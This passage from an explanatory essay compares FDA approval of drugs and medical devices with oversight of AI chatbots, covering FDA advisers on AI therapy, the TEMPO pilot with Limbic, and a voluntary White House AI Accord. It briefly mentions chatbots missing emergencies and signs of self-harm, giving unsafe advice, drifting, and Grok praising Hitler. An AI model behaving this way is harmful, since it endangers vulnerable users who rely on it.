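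AI Now's argument about leverage is the strongest of these, and the Vioxx case supports it. After approval, Merck had little commercial reason to run a trial designed to measure heart risk, and the FDA's power to order one was weak until Congress strengthened it in 2007. AI companies similarly have little reason to publish unflattering results. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health without publishing how often it missed emergencies, a figure that an approval authority could have demanded.

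### Uses, updates and benefits

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use. A general chatbot has no single use, but a regulator could still approve it for particular ones. Drug approval doesn't cover every use either, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes.

The bigger difficulty is deciding which uses a company must answer for. Under American device law, this depends largely on what the company says its product is for, so a company can often avoid review by making no medical claim. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." A regulator could close this gap by also considering how people can be expected to use a product, but it would then have far more products to review and would need the staff to review them.

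Frequent updates are another problem. Every batch of an approved pill must have the same composition, but a company may change a chatbot several times a month. For devices, the FDA already accepts a plan that describes which changes the maker expects to make and how it will test them. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. This could work for a new system prompt, but less well for a new model whose abilities the developer can't predict.

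Many products also run on somebody else's model. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA holds the device's maker responsible for evaluating the finished product and is asking how makers can detect and respond to changes a supplier makes to its model.

A regulator can approve a drug with severe side effects because it knows what the patient gains, such as extra months of life. For a general chatbot, there is no agreed way to add up better essays, faster programming and company for a lonely person, or to weigh them against a few people's delusions. The problem is much smaller for a chatbot with one specific use. For example, a trial can measure whether a therapy chatbot reduces depression and how often it fails to recognize that a patient is suicidal.

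### Free speech, delay and cost

Unlike a drug, a chatbot produces words, and American courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires official permission before someone speaks. A company could therefore challenge an approval law under the Constitution. The settlement in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI left open how far free speech protects a chatbot's output. The FDA already requires well-controlled trials for some software that delivers psychological treatment, so a rule limited to medical uses would probably be easier to defend in court than one covering every chatbot.

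Approval also delays good products. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half since Congress tightened the rules in 1962, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that many of the missing drugs would have been of little use. But Peltzman was right that people judge regulators unevenly, because someone harmed by an approved drug can blame the FDA, while someone who would have benefited from a delayed one usually never finds out.

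The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI, warning that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would pay for the trials, but it acknowledges that the rules could be wrong "in either direction". Small companies have a particular reason to worry, because a large competitor can more easily afford a trial and withstand a long wait.

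### The FDA's advisers on AI therapy

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair excluded broadly available AI tools at the outset. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. Patients would use it alone at home.

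The committee thought that such a chatbot could help people who had no therapist, but might miss signs of self-harm, give unsafe advice or change as its model drifted. Before release, members wanted trials that:

- compared the chatbot with something better than a waiting list
- excluded as few kinds of patient as possible
- measured how well people functioned in daily life as well as their symptoms
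- counted how often the chatbot missed a danger

According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), committee members suggested testing the device in steps, starting under a clinician's supervision. After release, monitoring should collect the same kinds of evidence as the trials. Members were more worried about a version sold without a prescription, especially one that diagnosed people by itself. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials run by specialists.

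Outside speakers disagreed about how much monitoring can achieve. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. He wanted it to examine the danger of drift before release, and feared that companies would use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against people they had harmed. Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher, thought developers should test their own models as they change, while the FDA audits how they do it. The two proposals are compatible, since the FDA could refuse to authorise a product until the developer showed that its monitoring could detect drift.

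Jacobson's own chatbot, Therabot, shows that a proper trial is possible. He told the committee that it had produced strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. But his team checked all the messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial is stronger evidence for a supervised chatbot than for one that a patient uses alone.

### From the discussion paper to the pilot

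In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper says explicitly that it is neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy. It would rank products by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be. It borrows from the way doctors qualify, suggesting that a product first take benchmark tests and then undergo some form of clinical check, such as running alongside a clinic without affecting anyone's care.

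The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, the device specialist Lenz (2026) notes that the agency has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. Experience with drugs gives it good reason to hesitate, because voluntary reports miss most side effects. The exchange makes more sense if monitoring means regular tests and clinicians reviewing samples of conversations, both of which the paper mentions, and if the FDA can quickly stop a product that performs badly.

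*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper. The agency has not issued guidance on generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI but, according to the health department, none that use generative AI. A possible exception, described in the consultancy Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, is a device cleared in 2025 in which an AI voice agent has a limited role.

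The FDA is already trying out a version of the exchange. According to its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may let selected companies offer a device without prior authorisation while they collect data on real patients. It began taking applications in January 2026 and expects the companies to apply for authorisation later. A company may also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review.

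MedTech Dive reported that the London company Limbic is one of the first four participants in the FDA pilot. Its AI voice agent gives people with depression or anxiety 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews the sessions and receives safety alerts in real time. Limbic told Fierce Healthcare that it had submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies.

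This partly follows the advisers' recommendations, because a clinician supervises the treatment. But the FDA asks participants only for data showing that the device is adequately safe and can reasonably be expected to help. It also wants goals for patients' outcomes, but its description of the pilot doesn't mention a comparison group. Many people with depression improve without treatment, so Limbic's patients could improve even if the calls had no effect. The FDA also limits the pilot to devices without the potential for serious risk. A device that provides therapy for depression arguably doesn't meet that condition, even with a clinician on hand, since the advisers' main worry was that a chatbot would miss signs of self-harm.

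### The White House Accord

Commercial chatbots are outside the FDA's remit, even though many people use them for mental health support. Strict rules for products marketed as therapy could therefore push people towards products that aren't. The federal government's main arrangement with the companies behind the leading chatbots is a voluntary accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

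On 3 December the companies agreed to the first deadlines. By 31 December each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there are no penalties for missing the dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gives 31 January as the date for minimum standards on internal controls, so the companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to settle those standards.

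The American arrangements differ most in who can stop a release:

| Product | Evidence before release | Who can stop the release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | Usually at least two controlled trials | FDA | Manufacturer reports side effects; FDA can require studies |
| Most AI medical devices | Equivalence to an older device | FDA | Manufacturer reports problems and recalls faulty devices |
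| Device in the FDA's pilot | Data on safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit | FDA, by refusing a place | Company collects data on real patients |
| General chatbot from a company in the Accord | No federal approval | The company | Internal team and outside auditor monitor the models |

Drug companies pay for their own trials, but the FDA still gets useful evidence from them because its staff can examine the data and refuse approval. Under the Accord, AI companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, which critics may object to. An auditor may find a danger just as well as the FDA would, but the company can still decide to release the model.

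An audit of models could also miss changes to the rest of the product, such as the new system prompt that preceded Grok's praise of Hitler. The FDA, by contrast, expects a device's maker to evaluate the finished product. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding. A binding Accord would matter most if it let someone outside the company see the auditor's findings and delay a release because of them.
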